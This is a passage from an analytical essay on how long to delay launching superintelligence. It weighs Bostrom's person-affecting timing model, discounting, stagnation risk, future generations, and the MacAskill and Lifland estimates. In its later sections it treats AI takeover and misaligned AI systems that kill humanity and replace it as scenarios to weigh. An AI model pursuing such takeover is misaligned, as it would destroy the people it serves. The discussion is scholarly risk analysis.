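The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next assumes that safety work reduces the risk while people wait. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, which adds 2% of 1,400 years, or 28 years, to life expectancy. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with an 80% chance of success, which subtracts 28 years. The gain and loss cancel out, apart from the year of ordinary life that people get while they wait.

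A risk of 20% must therefore be close to the break-even point. The exact formula is

r* = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + λ),

where λ is about 0.105 if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. This gives a break-even risk of 18.6%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% is eight months. Binder's model gave 30 years for much the same case, because it counted only a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity, not each person's 2.5% chance of dying.

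The table shows the best delay for some of the cases in Bostrom's paper. (One cell, 31 years, corrects a misprint that a reader found.)

| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
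| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

As in Binder's model, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, another year of waiting helps so little that people should accept a risk of up to 69%, the break-even level. At 90% a year, the break-even risk is about 1%, but a risk that starts at 50% falls that far in under two years. With that starting risk, the best delay never exceeds ten years. It is longest when safety work removes about 8% of the risk each year, and there is no reason to wait if the rate is below about 2.3%.

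The number of years people would live after a successful launch hardly matters if it is large. If they lived for a million years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk in the 10% row would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if AI added just 20 years of life, the break-even risk would fall to 6.4%, and the best delay from a 20% starting risk would be almost 11 years. The case for an early launch therefore depends on AI greatly extending or improving life.

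### Why discounting can favour either side

If a person has a pure time preference and discounts each future year by 3%, the centuries that AI might add are worth much less today, while the next few decades keep most of their value. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

But discounting also makes waiting worse, because it postpones whatever AI would improve. With a discount rate of ρ, Bostrom's break-even risk is the product of two factors:

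r* = [1 − q<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>1</sub> + ρ)/(q<sub>1</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + ρ))] × (m<sub>0</sub> + ρ)/(m<sub>0</sub> + ρ + λ).

The expression in square brackets is the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. It falls as ρ rises, because most of the benefit of a long life comes far in the future. The fraction after it rises with ρ, because impatient people lose more by waiting.

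If AI only lengthens life, the fall always outweighs the rise, so discounting favours a later launch. If AI also makes life much better, people start to benefit in the first year after launch, and discounting favours an earlier one. The table applies the formula to a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | AI only lengthens life | Life is also twice as good | Life is also ten times as good |
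| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

The direction changes when the improvement in quality of life, q<sub>1</sub>/q<sub>0</sub> − 1, exceeds (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/λ. At this rate of safety progress, that requires life to become only about 23% better. If safety work removes 1% of the risk each year, life has to become about 3.4 times as good.

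Even an infinitely good life after the launch would not always justify launching immediately. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, the break-even risk cannot exceed 34%. Above that level, a short wait makes people more likely to reach that life.

### Caution about one's own life

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even if $10,000 were added to the offer. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. He raises the total number of years, adjusted for quality and discounting, to the power 1 − γ, and sets γ at 0.26 to match studies in health economics. (Jones's models use a different γ, which applies to consumption.) Without discounting, 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

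This makes people somewhat more patient. If life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 when the starting risk is 50%. When the starting risk is 20%, the best delay rises from zero to about a year, and the risk at launch is still 18%.

The adjustment may be too small. With γ at 0.26, a person would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that too.

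### The old, the sick and the poor

Using an average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict of interest between older and younger people. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and AI's only benefit would be longer life. The formula then gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People who are poor or in constant pain also have more reason to hurry, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

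Many theories of fairness give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom concludes that this would usually make the best launch date earlier, since the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait for better odds. Although poor countries have younger populations, he points out that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Bostrom argues against the view that the young should come first because the old have already had their share of life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Both will die at 30, but a single dose of a drug could let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just for having lived fewer years.

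A more serious challenge is the idea that living longer adds little value after about seventy years. On that view, the old gain little from a launch and the young could lose decades, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks old age seems less valuable because people are often ill and lonely then, not because the years themselves are worth less. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that people in their eighties want to go on living, though it can't show how much they would value their five-hundredth year.

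### What the paper excludes

Bostrom deliberately leaves out possible future generations and says a full judgement would have to consider them. He also sets aside aliens, the moral status of digital minds, and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation. He adds that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. In a reply to critics, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more complex view.

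Even so, he sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing before full use. One reader complained that phrases like this drop the condition that only existing people count. The complaint is fair, because in the paper's conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that condition. Without it, the slogan could easily be quoted as advice for all of humanity.

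### People care about more than their own years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of life-years omits other things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for family roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. He said that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

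His first answer works for relatives who are already alive, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because nobody has an opposite wish of similar strength to cancel it. If people now alive have that wish, even a person-affecting view should count it, unless the view counts only how long and how well they live.

A fairly small concern for future generations is enough to extend the best delay from months to more than a decade. A reader of Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months is best for people now alive and gives them an average of 1,120 years of life. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%.

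Defenders of the paper doubt that most people have even that much concern. Birth rates are falling, and one defender cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest terms. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on the current population than on future generations, to whom they often leave large debts. But people can care less about the future than about the present without being indifferent to extinction, and the 10% test requires only modest concern.

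Another reader imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Under the simplest model, the deal is worth taking because it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that his later models include other factors, and that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. That distinction is reasonable, but the example still shows that a higher average life expectancy is not enough by itself to justify a gamble.

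### Nobody can refuse the operation

A heart patient decides whether to have surgery and risks only their own life, but nobody could opt out of a launch of superintelligence. A healthy 20-year-old would face the same risk as a dying 80-year-old. Kulveit objected that the model gives the decision to a social planner and leaves out what the patient wants.

Bostrom answered that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, just as a patient can ask for the odds before deciding. He also expects that the actual decision process will probably not be ideal or fully legitimate. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery analogy is still weaker than it looks, because consent is a large part of what makes risky surgery acceptable.

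Another reader pointed out that many religious and conservative people dislike the idea of radically longer lives, perhaps almost as much as the prospect of extinction. For someone who doesn't value extra years, the case for launching would have to rest on a better quality of life.

### If rejuvenation is slow, scarce or possible without AI

In the models, death rates fall for everyone on the day of the launch. If they fell 20 years later instead, the threshold for launching now rather than never would drop only from 97% to 95%, because people who survived until then would still gain centuries of life. But with a 3% discount rate, the same delay would cut the threshold from 44% to 21%.

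Unequal access to life-extending treatments matters more. Bostrom largely leaves aside the question of who would benefit most from AI, but one reader asked why everyone should expect a longer life when the treatments might go only to billionaires. If only one person in a hundred received them, average life expectancy would rise to about 54 years and the threshold would fall to 25%. The other 99 would face the full risk of extinction and gain no extra years. Poor people would then have the least reason to want faster AI development, unless AI improved their lives in other ways.

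A launch could also go wrong without killing everyone. Another reader feared that the owners of an obedient AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the successful outcome is good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

Medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. If there were a 50% chance that it would give people now alive the same 1,400 years, the threshold for launching now rather than never would also be 49%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough, or even a firm expectation of one, would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could postpone the launch for 50 years and face less danger of dying over those 50 years than they now face in ten years. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough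 is. His main results depend on it being unlikely, since they hold the death rate at 2.5% a year until the launch.

### What stagnation means to people now alive

Bostrom assumes, as Jones does in his second model, that medicine stops improving without AI, so raising the 97% threshold to allow for medical stagnation would count the same loss twice.

A long stagnation is bad for people now alive because they would die before it ended. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, 39% of them would die during a stagnation of 20 years, and 92% during one of 100 years. The true figure for 100 years would be higher, because death rates rise with age. A stagnation that outlasts everyone now alive is as bad for them as a permanent one.

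The probability that humanity survives, by contrast, keeps falling the longer stagnation lasts. With a background risk of 0.07% a year, the chance that a stagnation ends in an existential catastrophe rises from 1.4% if it lasts 20 years to more than 99% if it lasts ten thousand. MacAskill and Lifland's disagreement about whether stagnation would last 600 years or more than a thousand can therefore matter to people who care about humanity's distant future, but not to anyone who counts only people now alive.

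Bostrom's timing model has no term for stagnation, but one is easy to add. Suppose each year of delay brings a probability s of a stagnation that outlasts everyone now alive, during which nobody builds superintelligence. Without discounting or a change in the quality of life, the break-even risk becomes

r* = (1 − m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>) × (m<sub>0</sub> + s)/(m<sub>0</sub> + s + λ).

With 10% safety progress, an s of 0.4% raises the break-even risk from 18.6% to 21%, and an s of 0.9% raises it to about 24%. If the starting risk is 50%, the best delay falls from 9.4 years to 8.2 years with the lower s and 7.1 years with the higher. Both values of s come from Lifland's and MacAskill's 2022 forecasts and are probably far too high for a delay of less than ten years. The ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year is several times larger than either value, so people who count only the living have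 a strong reason to hurry even if stagnation never comes.

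## Future generations, discounting and the worth of AI successors

On the impersonal view, someone who might be born in ten thousand years counts as much as someone alive today. Extinction is then far worse than eight billion early deaths, because it also prevents every later life. People who hold this view have much less reason to hurry than people who count only the living.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

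*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

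But galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total. If the future lasts T years and each year is equally good, starting d years late loses d/T of its value. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of its value. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

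More exactly, a delay that raises the chance of survival from p to p + Δ is worth having if

d/T < Δ/(p + Δ).

Raising the chance from 80% to 81% therefore justifies a delay of up to 12 million years. The case for some delay doesn't depend on a very long future, because the same gain would justify waiting ten years if humanity had more than about 800 years ahead of it.

Bostrom also pointed out in 2003 that people who count only existing lives should care about speed as well as safety. His 2026 timing model is based on counting only existing lives.

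### What lost centuries count for

Lost time hardly matters on the impersonal view, even when a stagnation lasts for centuries. A stagnation of 600 years, Lifland's average, would take up less than a millionth of a billion-year future. If the background risk were 0.07% a year, the same stagnation would also carry a 34% chance of existential catastrophe, an expected loss more than half a million times larger than the lost years. On this view, it therefore makes almost no difference that the break-even formula leaves out the lost years.

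Permanent stagnation is another matter, because it would be nearly as bad as extinction.

This limits how far anyone can use the distant future to argue for speed. A thousand lost years are as bad as a 0.0001-percentage-point rise in extinction risk. Someone who fears a thousand-year stagnation for the sake of future generations must therefore think a one-percentage-point rise in extinction risk is 10,000 times worse than the lost time. Their case for faster AI must depend on the catastrophes that stagnation might bring, or on the chance that stagnation never ends.

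### How discounting changes the exchange rate

With a pure time preference of 1% a year, welfare 100 years away keeps about 37% of its weight, and welfare 1,000 years away keeps about 0.005%. If every year is equally good, the whole future counts for as much as 100 undiscounted years.

The table shows how quickly this shrinks the loss from extinction. The third column assumes that the population stays constant and that people now alive die at 2.5% a year, as in Bostrom's 2026 model. The last column assumes that nearly all the value of the future comes after the launch of advanced AI.

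| Discount rate | Weight of the whole future | Loss from extinction, compared with the loss to the living alone | Longest delay worth accepting to raise survival from 80% to 81% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (billion-year future) | 1 billion years | 25 million times | 12 million years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 250 times | 124 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 26 times | 12 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 3.5 times | 15 months |
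| 3% | 33 years | 1.8 times | 5 months |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, counting future generations still makes extinction a greater loss, but no longer overwhelmingly so. Distant galaxies add almost nothing to that loss at any of the positive rates. Settling the supercluster would multiply the population by 10<sup>13</sup>, but 3,000 years of discounting at 1% would cancel that gain, and even light takes tens of millions of years to cross the supercluster.

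Adding a discount rate to the break-even formula has the same effect as raising h, the yearly loss from waiting, by the same amount. The earlier example assumed a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, with h at 0.1%. In that example, a discount rate of 1% cuts the best delay from 30 years to seven, and a rate of 3% cuts it to zero.

Discounting also reduces the importance of the small chance that a stagnation lasts very long. In MacAskill's example of a stagnation that would probably last 200 years but could last 10,000, the unlikely case accounts for 85% of the expected length. If the stagnation starts today and each year is discounted at 1%, the 200-year case counts as 86 years and the 10,000-year case as 100, so the unlikely case accounts for only 11% of the total. An advocate of speed who appeals to time preference therefore weakens the argument based on the danger of a 10,000-year stagnation.

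### Should later people count for less?

The case for a zero discount rate is that suffering is equally bad whenever it happens. A broken leg will hurt as much in 2126 as it does in 2026. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today outweighs more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. At that rate, a ruler in 1026 would have been right to save one subject even if this caused 20,000 deaths today, which is very hard to believe.

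Many ordinary reasons for discounting have nothing to do with time itself. Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar does less for them, but Jones's γ already accounts for this. They may also never exist because a catastrophe came first, but the background risk accounts for that. Adding a discount for either would count it twice.

Defenders of a positive discount rate can reply that people owe more to their contemporaries, as they owe more to their own children than to strangers. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify a steady yearly discount. People born in a thousand years and people born in two thousand are equally strangers to anyone alive now, yet a 1% rate gives the first group about 20,000 times as much weight as the second.

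A better argument is that a zero discount rate can require too much sacrifice. If the future lasts a billion years, a permanent improvement of one part in ten million would be worth as much as everything good in the next century. Few people believe the present generation should give up everything for a gain nobody would notice.

Bostrom mentions a more technical problem with rejecting discounting in moral questions, as utilitarians commonly do. An action might affect infinitely many people, and two infinite totals of value are hard to compare. A positive discount rate can make them finite.

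But a very small discount rate might be enough to solve that problem, and at 0.01% a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival still outweighs a century of delay. For delays of a few years, the answer changes only when the rate is near 1%. A government may use such a rate because its voters care more about the near future, but that doesn't show that later lives are worth less.

### Are the long-run effects too uncertain?

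Barnett rejects the impersonal case for delay without relying on discounting. He objects that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. Experts disagree about the effects of housing policy over twenty or thirty years, despite plenty of data. No government would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that the benefits would arrive over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should likewise give most weight to effects people can foresee, such as deaths from disease during a delay.

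Extinction is the obvious exception, because it is much easier to predict that extinction would leave no descendants than to predict what descendants would do. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that would end all complex life, but not for AI, because AI systems might survive and build a civilisation of their own.

He also doubts that preventing an AI takeover would keep humans in control for good. It might only postpone the loss of control, and even a long postponement would be brief by astronomical standards. David Denkenberger replied to Barnett that this argument requires near certainty, because the stakes are still astronomical if there is even a small chance that humans would keep control permanently and that their future would be much better. Assuming a billion-year future, a decade's delay that lowered takeover risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile if the effect had more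 than about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting.

This shows that the stakes could be enormous, but not that delay is the better choice. If delay were as likely to make the distant future worse as to make it better, the possible gains and losses would cancel out, however large they were. Barnett's argument is strongest when he asks for an effect that is predictable as well as permanent.

MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that the instability of past societies is poor evidence about whether future ones will last. Rulers used to die, and their successors changed course. With advanced AI, a government could give a system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goal. Such a constitution might last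 indefinitely.

If he is right, decisions made this century could affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts. But delay could improve those decisions by giving democracies time to agree on rules for AI, or make them worse by giving a dictatorship time to catch up.

Some broad predictions may still be possible. Charlie Guthmann, another of Barnett's readers, imagined someone five million years ago trying to predict what the arrival of humans would mean for chimpanzees. A careful observer could not have predicted the details, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that chimpanzees would decline. Guthmann also complained that Barnett treats AI's harms as unknowable and its benefits as nearly guaranteed, even though a new drug takes at least about seven years to be approved. The complaint is partly fair, but deaths from disease during a delay are much easier to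 estimate than anything about the next million years.

### What AI successors might be worth

Barnett also argues that less might be lost if AI destroyed humanity than if an asteroid did. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for eight billion people but would not necessarily prevent the 10<sup>23</sup> later lives in Bostrom's argument. The danger to people now alive would then have to be weighed against the benefits AI could bring them.

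The break-even formula can include this possibility. Let v be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of a human future. An AI catastrophe then destroys only 1 − v of the future's value, so a 20% risk counts as 20% × (1 − v). In the example where the best delay is 30 years, the delay falls to 23 years if v is 0.5 and to seven years if v is 0.9, and it falls almost to zero only when v reaches about 0.95. Barnett's argument therefore removes the impersonal case for delay only if AI successors would be worth, on average, nearly as much as humans.

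The average matters because nobody knows v. If AI successors were equally likely to create a future with no value or one twice as good as ours, v would average 1 and delay would have no impersonal benefit. If they had a 90% chance of creating a future with no value and a 10% chance of creating one as good as ours, v would average 0.1 and the best delay would be about 29 years.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) compares several moral perspectives, including concern for all conscious beings, for people now alive, and for the human species as such. Barnett thinks only the last, which he rejects, clearly favours a long delay to AI development. He expects advanced AI to be conscious because consciousness seems to arise in very different kinds of minds. Octopuses, for example, are widely thought to be conscious, although their nervous systems are very different from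 ours. AI systems might also share many of our moral concepts, since they learn from human writing. And few humans try to maximise everyone's welfare, so AI systems wouldn't have to be very altruistic to do as well as humans.

One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* answered with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold a thousand of them, and yours is one of the thousand. A future that weights all human sets of values equally gives yours a weight of one in a thousand. An AI system with values drawn at random from the million gives yours an expected weight of one in a million, so human control is a thousand times better by your standards.

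Barnett replied that each new human generation also brings new values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The commenter expected future humans to share more of his values than AI would, because they would share more of his background. That expectation is reasonable, but the thousandfold advantage comes from assuming that your values are already among the human ones. Someone who wants to judge the two futures impartially needs a separate reason to think human values are better.

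Another commenter argued that most of the future's value would come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, and very little would be a by-product of economic activity. If so, a conscious AI workforce might add little value unless somebody also wanted its members to flourish. Even two groups trying to create good experiences might disagree about which were best, and one might consider the other's efforts a hundred times less valuable than its own.

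### Could most futures be nearly worthless?

The extreme version of this reply is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that a future without them is almost worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests a precise version, in which the best uses are more than a thousand times as valuable as nearly all other likely uses. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people in the essay's straw polls would refuse a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The essay remains agnostic, and neither finding provides much evidence about minds very different from ours.

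If this view is right, AI systems with slightly different goals could fill the galaxies and produce almost nothing of value, but so could humans. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives humanity a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what the best feasible future would. He allows that a society run by AI systems could come close to the best future if the systems found the right moral view and acted on it. So v depends on how likely AI successors are, compared with humans, to aim at the best outcomes. If humans had a 10% chance of doing so and AI successors a 1% chance, v would be about 0.1, even though most futures of both kinds would be nearly worthless.

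Not every AI catastrophe would leave successors. Toby Tremlett, also replying to Barnett, pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could run the world's power stations. If the weapon killed everyone, AI would end too. But extinction without AI might not leave the universe empty. MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation if other mammals survived, and puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. He suggests that such replacements might lower the value of preventing extinction by 75%. Bostrom's ten million years would then become two and a half million, which is still far longer than any delay people are considering.

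If every surviving civilisation achieves only a tenth of what it could, a year's delay and an extinction both destroy a tenth as much value as they otherwise would, so the exchange rate between them stays the same. But delay might change how good the surviving future is. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would be as good as eliminating a 20% risk of catastrophe. An extra decade could be worth having if people used it to distribute power more widely before advanced AI arrived.

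A badly governed delay could lower the expected value of the future. Suppose a worldwide ban halved a 20% risk but led to a permanent authoritarian government. The ban would still raise the expected value if that government made every later year 5% worse, but would lower it if the government made every later year more than about 11% worse.

### Choosing under moral uncertainty

A person may be unsure whether to hold the impersonal or the person-affecting view. To combine the two, they need some way of comparing the stakes under each, and the method they choose can determine whether they conclude that AI development should be delayed.

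Barnett rejects a decade's delay that would lower extinction risk by one percentage point. About 600 million people would die during the delay, while the lower risk would save 80 million living people on average. If AI could have saved everyone who died, the delay would mean a net loss of 520 million lives, counting only the living. The impersonal view also counts future lives. A billion-year future with a constant population would contain about 10<sup>17</sup> of them, so lowering the risk by one point would save about 10<sup>15</sup> on average. The table shows how confident in the impersonal view someone must be to favour the delay under each of three methods.

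| Method | Confidence needed in the impersonal view |
| --- | --- |
| Count a life as equally valuable on both views and take the average | About 1 in 2 million |
| Follow whichever view seems more likely | Over 50% |
| Make the gap between a worthless outcome and the best one equal on both views, then take the average | About 87% |

In the last method, the delay gains 1% of the scale on the impersonal view and loses 6.5% on the person-affecting view. This assumes that survival leads to the best outcome. If surviving futures were only a tenth as good as that, the required confidence would rise to about 98%.

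Forethought lists several methods of comparing moral views and finds no consensus on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. Counting a life equally on both views seems natural, but then the view with the largest numbers determines the result almost regardless of how unlikely it is. Someone can always propose a view on which the future is a hundred thousand times more valuable, or ten billion times. Unless confidence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme view will dominate, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Putting all views on the same scale avoids this, but then a view on which the future contains 10<sup>17</sup> lives has no more influence than one on which it contains eight billion.

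The choice of method matters less if a delay removes a lot of risk. A year's delay results in about sixty million deaths, or 0.75% of people now alive, so anyone counting lives on either view should accept it if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Bostrom's 2026 model, which uses a higher death rate, the threshold is near two points when the risk is 20%. Amodei's words might suggest that one year could halve a 20% risk, which would easily exceed both thresholds. A year of slow research that removed only 2% of an 8% risk would lower it by 0.16 points, which would be worthwhile only to someone who gave future generations considerable weight.

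## From different inputs to opposite conclusions

In 2022 MacAskill and Lifland each published estimates of both stagnation and AI risk, so the break-even formula gives a launch date for each man's figures. Neither man did this calculation or has recommended the dates below.

### Three years or 28

Both calculations set the background risk (b) at 0.1% a year and assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year (λ). They spread each man's estimate of the chance of stagnation without advanced AI over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The AI risks are conditional on advanced AI arriving.

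| | MacAskill's 2022 inputs | Lifland's 2022 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of stagnation by 2100 without AI | 52% | 25% |
| Yearly stagnation rate (s) | 0.95% | 0.37% |
| Length of stagnation (D) | 1,000 years | 600 years |
| Chance that catastrophe strikes during it (L) | 63% | 45% |
| Yearly loss from waiting (h) | 0.70% | 0.27% |
| AI risk if launched now (r<sub>0</sub>) | 9% | 44% |
| Break-even risk (r*) | 6.5% | 2.6% |
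| Best delay | 3 years | 28 years |
| Chance of survival, launching now | 90.9% | 56% |
| Chance of survival, after the best delay | 91.3% | 90% |

The results fit what the two men wrote at the time. MacAskill did not know whether speeding up AI would be good, and on his inputs the best delay would gain less than half a percentage point. Lifland called speeding up AI progress bad in *My take on What We Owe the Future*.

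Lifland and MacAskill's different estimates of AI risk explain more of the 25-year gap than their different figures for stagnation do. If Lifland kept his stagnation figures but adopted MacAskill's 9% for AI risk, his best delay would fall from 28 years to 13. If he kept his AI risk estimate and adopted MacAskill's stagnation figures, it would fall only to 19.

MacAskill's headline figure of 3% for AI takeover doesn't assume that advanced AI arrives, so using it would wrongly imply that humanity should launch at once. The same mistake matters much less with Lifland's figures, where using 35% instead of 44% shortens his best delay by two years.

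### Changes that reverse the answer

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others.

| Change | Best delay, MacAskill's inputs | Best delay, Lifland's inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 years | 28 years |
| Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | Launch now | 73 years |
| Safety work removes 50% of the risk a year | 4 years | 9 years |
| Background risk is 0.013% a year | 20 years | 47 years |
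| Background risk is 0.2% a year | Launch now | 23 years |
| Stagnation never happens | 22 years | 38 years |
| Stagnation never ends | Launch now | 23 years |
| Stagnation cannot begin for ten years | 10 years | 28 years |
| The length of stagnation is uncertain | 10 years | 30 years |
| Pure time preference of 1% a year | Launch now | 14 years |
| AI successors are worth half as much as humans | Launch now | 21 years |
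| Only people now alive count | Launch now | 8 years |

With Lifland's inputs, these changes move the best launch date by as much as 45 years, but none of them makes an immediate launch best. With MacAskill's inputs, six of the eleven changes do, because his AI risk starts only slightly above the break-even level. A time preference of just 0.3% a year makes an immediate launch best with MacAskill's inputs, compared with about 7.5% with Lifland's. An immediate launch also becomes best if AI successors would be worth at least 28% as much as humans with MacAskill's inputs, or at least 94% with Lifland's.

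Slow safety progress could also reverse MacAskill's answer. With his inputs, launching at once is best if safety work removes less than about 7% of the risk each year, and nobody has measured the rate well enough to rule out a figure that low. With Lifland's inputs, launching at once is best only if the rate is below about 0.3%.

The three-year delay also depends on a higher background risk than MacAskill's own estimate. In the end notes to What We Owe The Future, he puts the risk that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1% and 1%, not counting a takeover by misaligned AI. The top of that range is about 0.013% a year, roughly an eighth of the 0.1% in the formula. With that figure, his best delay is 20 years, and at the bottom of his range it is 42 years.

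The world might stall at a more dangerous level of technology than today's, so a defender of the shorter delay could assume a risk of 0.013% until stagnation begins and 0.1% afterward. The best delay is then about five years. With MacAskill's inputs, the case for an early launch therefore depends on a stagnant world being about eight times as dangerous as he thought this century was.

Two other changes lengthen the best delay under MacAskill's 2022 views. The first replaces the fixed thousand-year stagnation with his own example of one that would probably last 200 years but could last 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe during stagnation then falls from 63% to 26%, and the best delay rises to 10 years. (In the same row, Lifland's stagnation has a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 years and otherwise lasts about 400.) The second change accounts for how slowly population declines. If population decline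 cannot cause stagnation in the first ten years, the best plan is to use those years for safety work and launch when the danger of stagnation begins. A decade is therefore a more reasonable result for MacAskill's 2022 views than three years.

His 9% estimate also covers only takeover by misaligned AI. In his notes, he gives a greater than 10% chance that values will be permanently locked in during this century. If a third of those cases resulted from advanced AI and were bad enough to count as catastrophes, and none overlapped with AI takeover, his AI risk would roughly double to 19%. The best delay would then be 11 years if safety work reduced the added risk as quickly as it reduced the risk of takeover, but alignment research alone might not reduce the added risk at all.

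Lifland wrote that further reflection could move his 35% estimate for AI takeover to anywhere from 10% to 90%. If we keep his 80% chance that AI arrives, the low end gives a risk of 12.5% and a best delay of 16 years. Even certain catastrophe would raise the best delay to only 37 years. The formula therefore gives a long delay across his whole range.

### When the delay might be permanent

With MacAskill's inputs, the best delay gains so little that a 0.5% chance of it becoming permanent cancels the benefit. With Lifland's, the delay is still worthwhile if that chance is as high as 38%. Two people who accept these different inputs could agree that a proposed treaty had a 5% chance of lasting forever and still disagree about whether to sign it.

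The highest acceptable chance of a delay becoming permanent depends on how much the delay gains, not on how long it lasts. If stagnation can't begin for ten years, MacAskill's inputs justify a ten-year delay as long as that chance is no more than 5%. Lifland's inputs allow a 38% chance, but this falls to about 6% at the low end of his range for the probability of AI takeover.

People who think every danger is small also have to consider the risk of permanent stagnation. The median superforecaster's figures from the 2022 tournament are 0.38% for AI and roughly 0.008% a year for everything else. With those figures, the best delay is 16 years if stagnation is left out, because even a small AI risk can justify waiting when the other risks are smaller still.

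But that delay would raise the chance of survival by less than a fifth of a percentage point, so it would do more harm than good if it had a 1-in-500 chance of becoming permanent. Adding Lifland's stagnation figures shortens the delay to four years, and adding MacAskill's makes an immediate launch best. For someone with these estimates, whether to delay and for how long depends almost entirely on stagnation and on how a delay might go wrong.

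### A ten-year delay and the newer estimates

Both sets of inputs are four years old. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, which leaves at most a 20% risk from all causes. If all of that risk came from AI and AI were certain to arrive, the best delay under his old stagnation figures would be 11 years.

*AI 2040* is a newer proposal from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland now works. In this scenario, which the project recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if such a plan is carried out.

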